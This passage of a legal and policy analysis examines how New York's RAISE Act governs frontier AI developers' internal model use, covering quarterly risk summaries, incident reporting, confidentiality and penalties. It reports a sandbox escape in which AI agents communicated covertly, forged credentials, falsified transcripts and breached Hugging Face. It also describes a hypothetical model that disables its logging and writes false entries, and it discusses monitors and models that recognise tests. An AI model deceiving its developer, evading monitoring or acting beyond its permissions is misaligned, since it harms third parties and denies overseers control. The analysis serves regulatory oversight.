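It is harder to say how formal an assessment has to be. A signed review before 600 engineers get access clearly qualifies, and one engineer's worried message to a colleague probably does not. A safety team memo that no manager approved might or might not qualify. The company can reduce the doubt by listing the kinds of documents it treats as assessments in its framework, as long as it doesn't use the list to exclude drafts with bad news.

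### When the summaries are due

Current DFS guidance turns the three-month interval into fixed dates, with summaries due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. National Law Review mentions no required form and advises developers to confirm which reporting period applies to them. Davis Polk's earlier account gives only the three-month interval, so National Law Review is the only source here for the 30-day deadline.

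The first full quarter under the Act ends on 31 March 2027, so the first summary should be due on 30 April. A developer that assessed its model in December 2026 could argue that it does not have to send a summary for a quarter before the law applied. However, if it still relies on that assessment in January, leaving the assessment out of the April summary would be hard to justify.

| Quarter | Summary due | Wait if staff first use a model on the first day of the quarter |
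|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | 30 April 2027 | 119 days |
| April to June 2027 | 30 July 2027 | 120 days |
| July to September 2027 | 30 October 2027 | 121 days |
| October to December 2027 | 30 January 2028 | 121 days |

If staff start on the last day of a quarter, the wait is only 30 days, though the company may have little to report by then. The example company's engineers start on 1 February, 88 days before the first deadline. If the company completes its review of the model on 20 January, DIGIT may not learn the result until 100 days later. By then, the researchers may have finished much of the successor.

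The public can therefore hear about a model before the regulator does. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 42 days after making an early version available to its staff. If New York's calendar had applied, the first summary covering the model would have been due on 30 April, 23 days after the announcement.

The quarterly schedule works better for models that stay in-house longer. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. At least one summary would have come due in that time, whenever the internal use began, because the longest wait for a summary is 121 days. But they also find that this period has become shorter for more recent models. When a developer plans to release a model, a quarterly summary will often reach DIGIT too late to add much to what the developer has already published. The summaries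 may be the only information DIGIT regularly gets about models that the company never releases.

### A schedule that follows events

A developer can ask for a different schedule, and DIGIT can refuse. The clause does not let DIGIT impose its own schedule, but section 1429 allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, which it could use to demand earlier notice of a new in-house model.

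Delaney and colleagues propose reporting when the risk changes, with the quarterly report as a backstop. A developer would ask three questions about each in-house system:

- Does it pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes its aims harder to check. If not, the developer has only its ordinary reporting duties.
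- Does the developer's existing argument that the system is safe still hold? If the developer has no such argument, or if new evidence has undermined it, the developer should report within 14 days.
- Have three months passed since the last report? If so, a new one is due even if little has changed, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

The example company has never released a model, so its in-house model would be in scope from the start, and the company would have no earlier safety argument to rely on. If the 14 days ran from the first ordinary use, the report would be due on 15 February, 74 days before the statutory deadline.

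The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. Developers often run many short-lived variants of a model in-house, and a company could spend much of its time deciding whether each one required a report. The guide helps by excluding minor changes, such as fixing a bug or adding a single tool, but the company would still judge for itself which changes are minor. Even so, this schedule suits in-house models better than fixed quarters, because DIGIT would hear about a risky model around the time staff start using it. However, the schedule is voluntary, and a developer with something awkward to report has little reason to choose it.

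### What a useful summary contains

The Act does not define "summary" or list what one must include. Delaney and colleagues ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They consider two sources of danger: a model that acts harmfully on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals it. Either could sabotage the company's research, cause a catastrophe directly, or move the model's weights outside the company. For each source, the developer would present evidence on means, motive and opportunity. The guide takes this scheme from then-forthcoming work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

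| | Model acting on its own | Employee or contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on software and AI-research tasks; share of the company's real engineering tasks it can complete; ability to hide its reasoning | Help the model gives with weapons or cyberattacks, compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Behavior in staged tests where it appears to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; suspicious incidents | Background checks; breaches of security rules; number of people flagged as a concern |
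| Opportunity | Permissions; share of its code that goes into use without human review; share of planted misbehavior that monitoring catches | Number of people at each level of access; logging; actions that need more than one person's approval |

The three kinds of evidence will not stay equally useful. An argument that a model lacks the means to do harm gets weaker as models improve. Limits on opportunity are more durable if the company keeps testing its controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a sufficiently capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, since a model may behave well only because it has recognized a test.

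The example company shows why one conclusion for a whole company would not be enough. For ordinary coding, it can argue that the model has limited opportunity for sabotage because an engineer approves each change. It can't argue this for the work on the successor, where the model runs unchecked and can reach its own weights. There it would have to argue that the model is incapable of serious sabotage or not inclined to it.

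Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, ask for facts more than for an argument. Their list has 15 questions in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A developer would report, for example:

- whether the in-house model is a variant of one it has released;
- what share of the computing it spends on running models in-house goes to its internally deployed models;
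- whether the model typically works without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews;
- how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards;
- which uses it prohibits, and roughly how many staff have access.

Answers like these are easy to compare from one quarter to the next. If human experts reviewed 90 percent of changes in March and 40 percent in June, DIGIT could ask about that specific drop, even if the company's overall conclusion had not changed. In a safety case, the company could explain why it thought the lower figure was acceptable, so DIGIT would be best served by having both the answers and a safety case.

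### Where the two papers fit the statute badly

Delaney and colleagues say that a developer need only show that in-house use adds no meaningfully greater risk than AI systems already available to the public. That is a sensible way to assess help with making weapons, and the Act excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form. It works less well for loss of control, because no public model has access to the example company's weight servers, so a comparison with public models would not measure that risk. Under the statutory definition, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and there is no general exception for risks that others have already created. A summary that gave only the additional risk could leave out part of what the company had assessed.

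The guide also leaves out accidents caused by a model's lack of skill, such as faulty code, and attacks by outsiders who have no inside help. If the company has assessed how such events could cause in-house use to lead to a catastrophe, the words "any assessment" still cover that assessment.

Charnock and colleagues limit their questions to *privileged tasks*, meaning work that shapes the developer's AI research, development or core systems. Their definition covers released models when staff use them for such tasks, but not ordinary office work. New York's "internal use" has no such limit. If the company gave its marketing staff a version of its model without safety filters, and someone used it to plan an attack, the risk would come from internal use even though writing advertisements is not a privileged task.

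### How good the evidence has to be

A summary that lists safeguards gives a regulator little evidence that they work unless it also describes attempts to break them. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR staff member, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing the AI agents it uses internally and found several new vulnerabilities.

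Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report what share of known bad actions a monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. They also want developers to set out the best arguments against their own conclusions and give reasons for leaving out any evidence. For example, METR explained in its assessment of GPT-5 that some tests for sabotage were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act independently.

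This kind of testing costs money, and a new round every three months could become a formality. Both papers propose ways to limit the burden. Charnock and colleagues suggest running standard tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that the most capable models may score near the maximum on two of the tests they recommend, which would make the results less informative. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer cite recent expensive studies instead of repeating them, if the results are still valid.

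DIGIT does not have to adopt either paper's proposals. Delaney and colleagues add that reports are useful only to the extent that the regulator can judge them. A small office might learn more from ten comparable figures than from a hundred pages of argument.

### What could be public

Although New York keeps the whole summary confidential, both papers recommend that developers publish part of the same information.

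Delaney and colleagues divide the evidence by source of danger. They consider evidence about a misbehaving model more suitable for a public summary. They put most evidence about insiders in a separate confidential annex, because describing how a company watches its staff would help a thief among them. They also warn that an AI system might read a published report and learn how its developer monitors it.

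Charnock and colleagues divide information about capabilities and usage by level of detail. A company could tell the public that it uses a model to write code and produce training data, but tell only regulators or trusted outside reviewers which systems the model works on. It could publish rough or adjusted shares of computing, and reveal after a short delay how a model relates to the company's released models. Exact figures could help competitors or prompt them to speed up their own in-house research.

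Companies may also fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove this risk, but argue that developers themselves benefit from finding a worrying practice early. That argument is persuasive if the company did not know about the danger, but less so if it knowingly accepted the danger to work faster.

### A model summary

The example company's first summary might read as follows. The test results are invented.

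> This summary covers internal-use risk from 1 January to 31 March 2027. Staff have used one frontier model in-house since 1 February, and no outsider has access. We assessed the risk on 20 January and again on 22 March. Six hundred engineers use the model for company code and approve each change. Twelve researchers use it to build a successor. For that work, it runs for up to two days without a human check, can start training runs, and can reach the servers that hold its weights. Twenty testers use it on an isolated network. To assess means, we gave the model 40 long engineering tasks from our own codebase, and it completed 31. We think it could hide a flaw in training code from a hurried reviewer. To assess motive, we ran 200 tests, in which it tried once to copy its weights. Our framework sets the limit at two attempts. We do not know how often it recognized that it was in a test. To assess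 opportunity, we instructed it to make 50 forbidden changes to a copy of the successor project. Monitoring caught 41, and four of the nine it missed altered training data. We consider the risk from ordinary coding low because engineers check each change. We are less confident that the risk from the successor work is low, and will repeat the monitoring test in May. The strongest objection to our conclusion is that a model able to hide its intentions could have produced the same test results. A confidential annex covers access levels, staff vetting, security breaches and protections against theft by insiders.

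The nine missed changes are the most valuable figure here because DIGIT can learn from it which safeguard may fail and in which project. If the company had written only that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable, it would have summarized its conclusion but not its assessment, and DIGIT could reasonably have asked for more. The minimum length and detail of a summary will remain uncertain until DIGIT issues a form or a court rules on the point.

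### Who can see the summaries

DIGIT must set up a confidential channel for the summaries and take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict access to authorized staff.

Despite these limits, section 1422(5) lets DIGIT send summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion, taking into account matters such as continuing danger and the need to coordinate. It "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general where appropriate, but need not send them. Before sharing, it may weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The section does not require DIGIT to warn the developer or get the developer's consent.

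One possible recipient is the research center at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review frameworks. The university is part of the state system, so it probably counts as a governmental entity. The center's researchers could check whether a company's tests justify its conclusions, which DIGIT's own staff may find difficult. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

The public may learn something about internal use indirectly, through an annual report that DIGIT must produce for the governor and legislative leaders from 1 January 2028. The report must include any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe trends in internal use, provided that this does not compromise trade secrets or security. The Act specifically requires anonymized information about critical safety incidents, but it has no equivalent requirement for the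 internal-use summaries.

### An apparent mistake in the public-records exemption

New York's Freedom of Information Law (article six of the Public Officers Law) lets anyone request records from state agencies. Section 1422(6) exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. Section 1421 covers the framework and the transparency report, which the developer must publish anyway.

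The mistake probably came from adapting California's law. SB 53 has both its framework requirements and its internal-use summaries in section 22757.12, as Delaney and colleagues' citations show. New York put the framework in section 1421 and the summaries in section 1422. Someone converting a reference to the California section could easily have chosen section 1421 for the summaries too.

A journalist requesting a summary could argue that the exemption does not apply, since the company did not submit the document under section 1421. New York courts generally interpret exemptions from the records law narrowly, so the argument is not frivolous. DIGIT could reply that "pursuant to" could refer to the assessments themselves, which the developer makes under its section 1421 framework. It could add that the journalist's reading would leave the exemption with almost nothing to protect, even though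 the Act elsewhere requires a confidential channel for these documents. A court would probably side with DIGIT. If it did not, the records law's separate exemption for trade secrets might still cover parts of a summary.

The clause on sharing avoids this problem because it does not cite section 1421. It exempts "any report transmitted" to another governmental entity, so a summary that DIGIT forwards to the attorney general is more clearly protected than the copy in DIGIT's own files. The legislature could correct this by changing one section number.

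The exemption applies only to requests under the records law. If someone injured by the model sued the company, a court could still order the company to hand over its copy of the summary.

### Filing in California and elsewhere

A company doing business in both states will usually have to file in California as well. SB 53 gives oversight to California's Office of Emergency Services, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. The California duty has applied since January 2026, so companies it covers will have experience with these summaries by New York's first deadline.

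A company can send both states the same document, because their laws use substantially the same words for internal-use risk, but it has to send it to each office separately. California's SB 53 lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, while in New York, DIGIT has to agree to the change. The simplest solution is to follow New York's quarterly dates and inform California in writing.

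A company should also check which models the document covers. If staff develop and use one of them entirely in California, the company can remove that model from the New York copy. It might prefer to leave the model in, because two versions of the same document are easy to confuse, but then it would be telling DIGIT about a model that the RAISE Act does not cover.

Delaney and colleagues designed their guide to work for the European Union too, which asks for more information than New York does. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must describe all their security mitigations, as well as how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing or evaluating other models. New York requires a description of expected use or a full list of security mitigations only if it forms part of an assessment.

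The Paypers reports that Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of safety compliance. If an auditor assesses catastrophic risk from the example company's internal use, the company may also have to summarize those findings for New York, because the phrase "any assessment" is not limited to the developer's own assessments.

### A proposal to share reports among states

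Each state would still see only what companies sent it, unless another state shared more. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states securely exchange confidential frontier AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This is more practical because DFS, which administers the Act, is a financial regulator.

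Narayan's argument for sharing begins with the danger of models that the public has never seen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated from one another found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for a test. The victim of such an incident may be in a state whose officials have never received a report on the model.

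Section 1422(5) seems to let DIGIT share summaries outside New York, since "other governmental entities" is not limited to New York agencies. Confidentiality is the harder problem, because New York can exempt a summary only from its own records law, not from that of a state that receives a copy. Before sending one, DIGIT would have to check whether the recipient's law protects it, and perhaps get a written agreement.

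The summaries would also still be slow to reach other states. Under New York's calendar, a developer that assessed an in-house model in July would not have to send the summary until 30 October, so the information could be months old even if other states received it immediately after that. The platform would be more useful for urgent warnings if states also used it for incident reports, which have much shorter deadlines.

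## Judging whether an in-house event must be reported

Quarterly summaries come too late if a model has broken out of a test environment or a thief has copied its weights. For urgent events, both versions of the act require the developer to report to the state within 72 hours. The original version covered events that showed an increased risk of extreme harm, while the amended version, with one exception, covers only events that have already injured someone or done catastrophic damage.

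### The original safety incident

The New York State Senate's print of the passed bill treated any known case of critical harm as a *safety incident*. It also listed four kinds of lesser event:

- (a) a frontier model acting autonomously and "other than at the request of a user";
- (b) the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
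- (c) the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit changes to a model;
- (d) unauthorized use of a frontier model.

These events counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Suppose an engineer asks the example company's model to fix one error, and it also tidies a neighboring file. That unrequested edit would not have met the standard, but the model giving itself access to the servers that hold its weights would have.

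The bill did not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A company that already rated its model as very dangerous could have argued that an escape only confirmed its estimate and did not increase the risk. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because it would have led to the fewest reports about the most dangerous models.

### Whether the original duty depended on deployment

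A large developer had to disclose "each safety incident affecting the frontier model". The clause does not mention deployment, but "the" seems to refer to a model already introduced in the section, which opens with what a developer must do "before deploying a frontier model". A company could therefore have argued that it had to report only on models it deployed.

The argument is weak. Even if "the frontier model" refers back to the opening words, those words describe a model the developer has not yet deployed. The drafters said so when they wanted a rule to depend on deployment, as they did for the record-keeping period. The definition of a safety incident also refers to "a frontier model" without qualification, and a thief can steal a model's weights before anyone uses it. The duty therefore probably covered every frontier model the developer had.

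The dispute would have mattered for models that staff were only training or testing, but not for ordinary in-house work, which counted as deployment anyway.

"Affecting" is also awkward, because a model that attacks another company's computers affects the victim more than itself. But a narrow reading would have left kinds (a) and (d) with almost nothing to cover, so it must have meant something close to "involving". The amended text avoids both problems by referring to incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models".

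### The amended critical safety incident

In the New York State Senate's print of the amended text, a *critical safety incident* is one of the following:

- (a) unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal from the company's systems), that results in death or bodily injury;
- (b) harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- (c) loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
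- (d) a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. One injured person is enough for (a) and (c), but (b) requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. If the example company's model escaped its control and destroyed $900 million of other companies' data, none of the three would require the company to report the damage. If the model instead crashed a warehouse robot and broke a worker's wrist, (c) would apply.

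Only (d) can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it applies only when all its elements are met. The exception for evaluations protects companies that deliberately give a model the chance to deceive them, since they would otherwise have to report more incidents as they did more testing.

Gluck's comparison of the New York and California laws could mislead a developer deciding whether to report an event. It adds "loss of property" to the harm that makes a loss of control reportable, but that phrase is not in New York's amended definition. It also describes New York as requiring "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, a phrase from the text that the amendments replaced.

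The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, including the laboratory with no revenue.

### Deadlines and contents

Both versions of the RAISE Act give two starting points for the 72-hour reporting deadline. The first is when the developer learns of the incident or, in the amended version, determines that one has occurred. The second is when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Both versions join these with "or" without specifying which governs. The earlier one should govern, because otherwise a company could delay its report by putting off deciding whether an incident had occurred.

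| | Original text | Amended text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days from discovery |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate rule | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Question about internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
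| Reports from the public | No provision | Accepted | Accepted |

Under the original Act, a report had to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The amended text also requires the company to state whether the incident was associated with internal use, which lets DIGIT count those incidents separately. The Act does not limit this question to unreleased models, so a company should answer yes if its staff were using a released model when the incident happened.

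The 24-hour notice goes to a police force, public safety agency or other authority appropriate to the incident. It does not clearly replace the report to DIGIT, so a careful company would send both. The rule also has a gap, because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model is about to injure someone for the first time and has not deceived its developer, no such incident has occurred yet, so the 24-hour period does not start.

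A developer in both states can prepare one report for New York's deadline and send California a copy. Waiting for California's deadline would make the New York report up to twelve days late.

The amended text also lets a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead. DIGIT must first designate the standard by regulation, and can do so only if the standard is substantially equivalent or stricter and aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The bill requires both conditions, though Morrison Foerster joins them with "or". The developer then declares its choice to DIGIT and sends it copies of its federal reports when it files them. A developer that chooses this route and violates the federal standard also violates the New York Act. The route replaces incident reports but not the summaries of internal-use risk. DIGIT may have little to designate since, as Mission Local notes,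 the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is the best available test of both definitions, although neither version of the RAISE Act governed it. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the released model GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the unreleased research model.

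#### Under the original text

The attack fits kind (a), because no user asked for it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. METR found that some agents assigned work to others, so OpenAI could have argued that those agents acted on a request. But "user" most naturally means a person. The attack also fits kind (c), because the controls meant to isolate the agents failed.

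There was also good evidence of increased risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. Citing the safeguards in its released products would have helped OpenAI little, because the risk came from testing a model without them. The original definition had no exception for evaluations, so the breach was very probably a safety incident.

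The clock might have started well before the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives several possible dates:

| What OpenAI staff learned | Date | Original text's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent was using a message board and had reached the internet without permission | Around 26 May | Around 29 May |
| Unusual network activity came from a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | 27 June | 30 June |
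| Someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | 5 July | 8 July |
| The agents' activity was probably connected to the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 23 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. If the findings of 5 July were enough to require a report, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand the message board or its significance. But the deadline depended on the facts a developer had learned, even if its leaders had not drawn the right conclusion from them. The better view is that the developer knew enough by 5 July, although a company could have argued that a compromised internal service did not yet point to mass harm.

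#### Under the amended text

The breach falls outside the first three categories because it caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage. That leaves category (d), which Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied to the breach in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They found each element uncertain and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

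**Deception.** Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might have used every means of solving the task. The August reports make deception more likely. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI reports that agents forged administrator credentials. But in the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that misleading a scorer is cheating on a test, not deceiving the developer. The state could reply that the scorer and the transcripts belong to the developer. The forged credentials are stronger evidence of deception because they got agents past a control, not just a scorer.

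**Evaluation.** California's law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI's test measured whether models could exploit weaknesses in assigned software, so KQED goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena consider the evaluation element arguably met, which is closer to the text.

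Arnold and Llerena regard increased risk as the hardest element. They argue that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that a breach with little damage is far from mass injury. However, a cyberattack without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control are both routes to catastrophic risk under the Act. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the case "a major warning shot", but that doesn't establish that the event made more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely.

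The August reports make the case for reporting stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote, but a developer could still defend a decision not to report. A cautious developer would report anyway, since an unnecessary report has little downside.

### The model that posted to GitHub

The day before disclosing its role in the breach, OpenAI said that another pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. KQED reports that OpenAI paused the model.

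If no user asked for the post, or the model's instructions forbade it, the episode fits kind (a) of the original definition. The escape from the sandbox also fits (c), if it was serious enough to be a "critical" failure. It is less clear than in the Hugging Face case that the episode showed an increased risk of critical harm. A harmless post is weak evidence of that risk, but the model's ability to leave a closed environment and act in public still matters, so a report would probably have been due.

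Under the amended text, the company almost certainly would not have to report the post. A post that injures nobody does not fit the first three categories, and disobedience alone is not deception. A model that ignores an instruction and publishes its work openly may be easier to catch than one that obeys while hiding something. The post could become reportable if the model disguised it as permitted traffic or gave staff a false account of it. Even then, the company would have to consider whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

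### A theft with no injury

Now suppose that on 10 March 2027 the example company discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its unreleased model.

The original text listed theft of model weights under kind (b), but the company would still have had to decide whether the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The theft would have shown such a risk if the company's tests had found that the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, because a thief can remove safeguards and run the model without supervision.

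The company would have had one technical defense. Harm by an outsider counted as critical harm only if better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented it. A company with excellent security could have argued that any harm the thief went on to cause would not count. Few companies could make that argument just after a theft, so a report would probably have been due by 13 March.

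Under the amended text, the company does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Category (a) covers exfiltration only if it results in death or bodily injury. Category (d) does not apply because a human stole the weights and the model deceived nobody. This is the clearest loss among the four cases. The Act requires the company to publish how it protects unreleased weights, but not to tell DIGIT promptly when that protection fails.

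DIGIT might learn of the theft from the next quarterly summary, due on 30 April, 51 days after the discovery, if the company assessed the theft as a risk of internal use. If the thief used the model to injure someone in September, the theft would become a critical safety incident, and the 72-hour reporting period would start when the company learned enough to suspect the connection. Even if the thief threatened an attack in the meantime, the 24-hour duty would not apply until someone was hurt.

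### A model that hides its actions during ordinary work

In the last case, on 9 March 2027, an engineer asks the example company's model to speed up some company software. The model stops the program that records its commands, works unrecorded for 11 minutes, and then writes false entries to fill the gap. The engineer discovers at 4 p.m. the next day that the entries are false.

The event fits kinds (a) and (c) of the original definition, although the company could have disputed whether an 11-minute gap was a "critical" failure. The evidence of increased risk is good, because the model has shown in real work that it can act unobserved and conceal having done so. The company would very probably have had to report the event.

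The amended text may also require a report, because the false entries are deceptive, they target the company's monitoring, and the model made them during ordinary coding rather than an evaluation. If the model had deleted a log only to free disk space, there would be no deception, even though the company would have lost the same information.

The remaining question is whether the event shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which depends largely on what the model did in the 11 minutes. If it tried to copy its weights or changed the successor's training code, the company should report the event. If it only took a forbidden shortcut through the company's software, the answer is arguable. The company could argue that the model hid little, and the state could argue that a model that falsifies records makes every other record less reliable.

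The company may need weeks to find out what happened, but a reasonable belief is enough, so it should not wait for certainty. On these facts, the safest deadline is 4 p.m. on Saturday, 13 March. If a committee waits until Monday to decide that the event qualifies, the report will already be late. California's deadline would be 25 March.

A report that covers all four required items can be very short:

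> On 9 March 2027, our in-house model turned off its command logging for 11 minutes while writing company code, then wrote false entries to fill the gap. We believe this is a critical safety incident because the model deceived us to avoid monitoring, did so outside any test, and had access that could have let it alter safety controls. The incident was associated with internal use.

DIGIT would not learn from this how the company found the false entries, whether the model had done the same before, or when engineers would start using it again. Arnold and Llerena list similar questions about the Hugging Face breach. The company may file an amended report if it learns more, but the Act does not require one. DIGIT could require one by rule, because its rulemaking power explicitly covers information after a critical safety incident.

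### The four events compared

| Event | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Report; very likely | Arguable |
| Model posts to GitHub | Report; likely | No report; nearly certain without deception |
| Theft of unreleased weights, no injury | Report; likely | No report; nearly certain |
| Model hides its actions during coding | Report; very likely | Report if it hid something dangerous; otherwise arguable |

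### What happened in California

California's definition, which Arnold and Llerena describe as identical to New York's, was in force at the time of both OpenAI episodes. No report to Cal OES about either is publicly known, but OpenAI may have filed one confidentially. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs developers to a confidential portal, and California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the breach.

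At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the outlet that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's answer is the best available evidence of how a regulator would read New York's wording, but it does not bind DIGIT or a New York court. He also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, when there was less public evidence of forged credentials and falsified records. At the same hearing, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

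### Fewer reports or earlier warnings

The requirement of actual harm came from California's SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), changes to the bill limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". KQED reports that legislators softened the bill to overcome industry pushback.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower definition. Coding agents often do things nobody asked for, and cheating on tests is common. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If a developer had to judge every such event within 72 hours, its staff would be filling in forms when they should be containing the problem, and a small state office might overlook serious reports among trivial ones. Injury is also easier to recognize than an increase in risk.

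This objection applies to kind (a) of the original definition but has little force against theft of weights, which is not trivial. The original text also limited reporting by requiring demonstrable evidence, and a report needed only three items. The amendments could have narrowed kind (a) while keeping theft and failed controls reportable even without injury.

The Hugging Face breach shows what the narrower definition can exclude. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The original text would probably have required a report on 8 July. That report alone probably would not have prevented the attack, because state officials would have had three days to understand something that OpenAI's own responders had not understood in almost six weeks. The requirement would more likely have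 helped inside the company, where someone would have had to decide whether the compromised service was a safety incident. Considering that question might have brought the message board to senior staff's attention.

Arnold and Llerena also object that category (d) requires a developer to know too much. The duty to report depends on deception and increased risk, which an investigation often has to establish. They propose covering more events but requiring only a simple notice at first, with a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would require reports of theft and loss of control even without harm, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. Their proposal answers most of the concern about burden, but someone would still have to define "unexpected".

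In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York may be able to act without a new law, because DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require a short notice when someone steals weights or a model escapes a sandbox, even if nobody is hurt. A developer might sue, arguing that the legislature deliberately left such events out of the statutory definition. DIGIT could answer that it was adding a separate report and leaving the definition unchanged.

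## Checking and enforcing what developers say about internal use

The developer writes its own framework, quarterly summaries and incident reports. The amended text gives no official the right to test the model or read the company's logs, so the state will usually need someone else to point out errors in the developer's account of an in-house model.

A missing summary is easier to spot because DIGIT's register shows which companies must send one. On 1 May 2027, DIGIT can see that the example company has sent nothing. It has no such check on a company that never registered.

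Suppose the company does file a summary, and states in it that an engineer approves every change the model makes to company code, though managers dropped that rule in March. DIGIT can put questions to the contacts the company named at registration, but the Act does not require the company to answer or hand over documents. The discrepancy might come to light if the company later released the model, or if the model injured someone who then sued. If the model stays in-house and hurts nobody, an employee is the most likely person to reveal it. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know about AI risks comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up, sometimes damaging their careers.

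### Penalties

Under the original text, a large developer that breached any duty in the Act's main section could face a penalty of up to $10 million for a first breach and up to $30 million for any later one. The attorney general could also seek *injunctive relief*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and *declaratory relief*, a court ruling on what the law requires.

The amended text, as printed by the New York State Senate, lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It lists four grounds for a penalty: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Its enforcement section does not mention court orders.

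The bill as introduced had no fixed maximum penalty. The New York State Senate's print of that bill capped penalties at 5 percent of the total computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones.

| | Introduced bill | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example company ($180 million computing cost) | $9 million, then $27 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
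| Laboratory ($400 million computing cost, no revenue) | $20 million, then $60 million | $10 million, then $30 million | None |
| Court orders named | Yes | Yes | No |

The example company takes in $1 million in less than five hours, so a penalty of that size is unlikely to determine whether it lets engineers use a valuable model. A public lawsuit might worry the company more.

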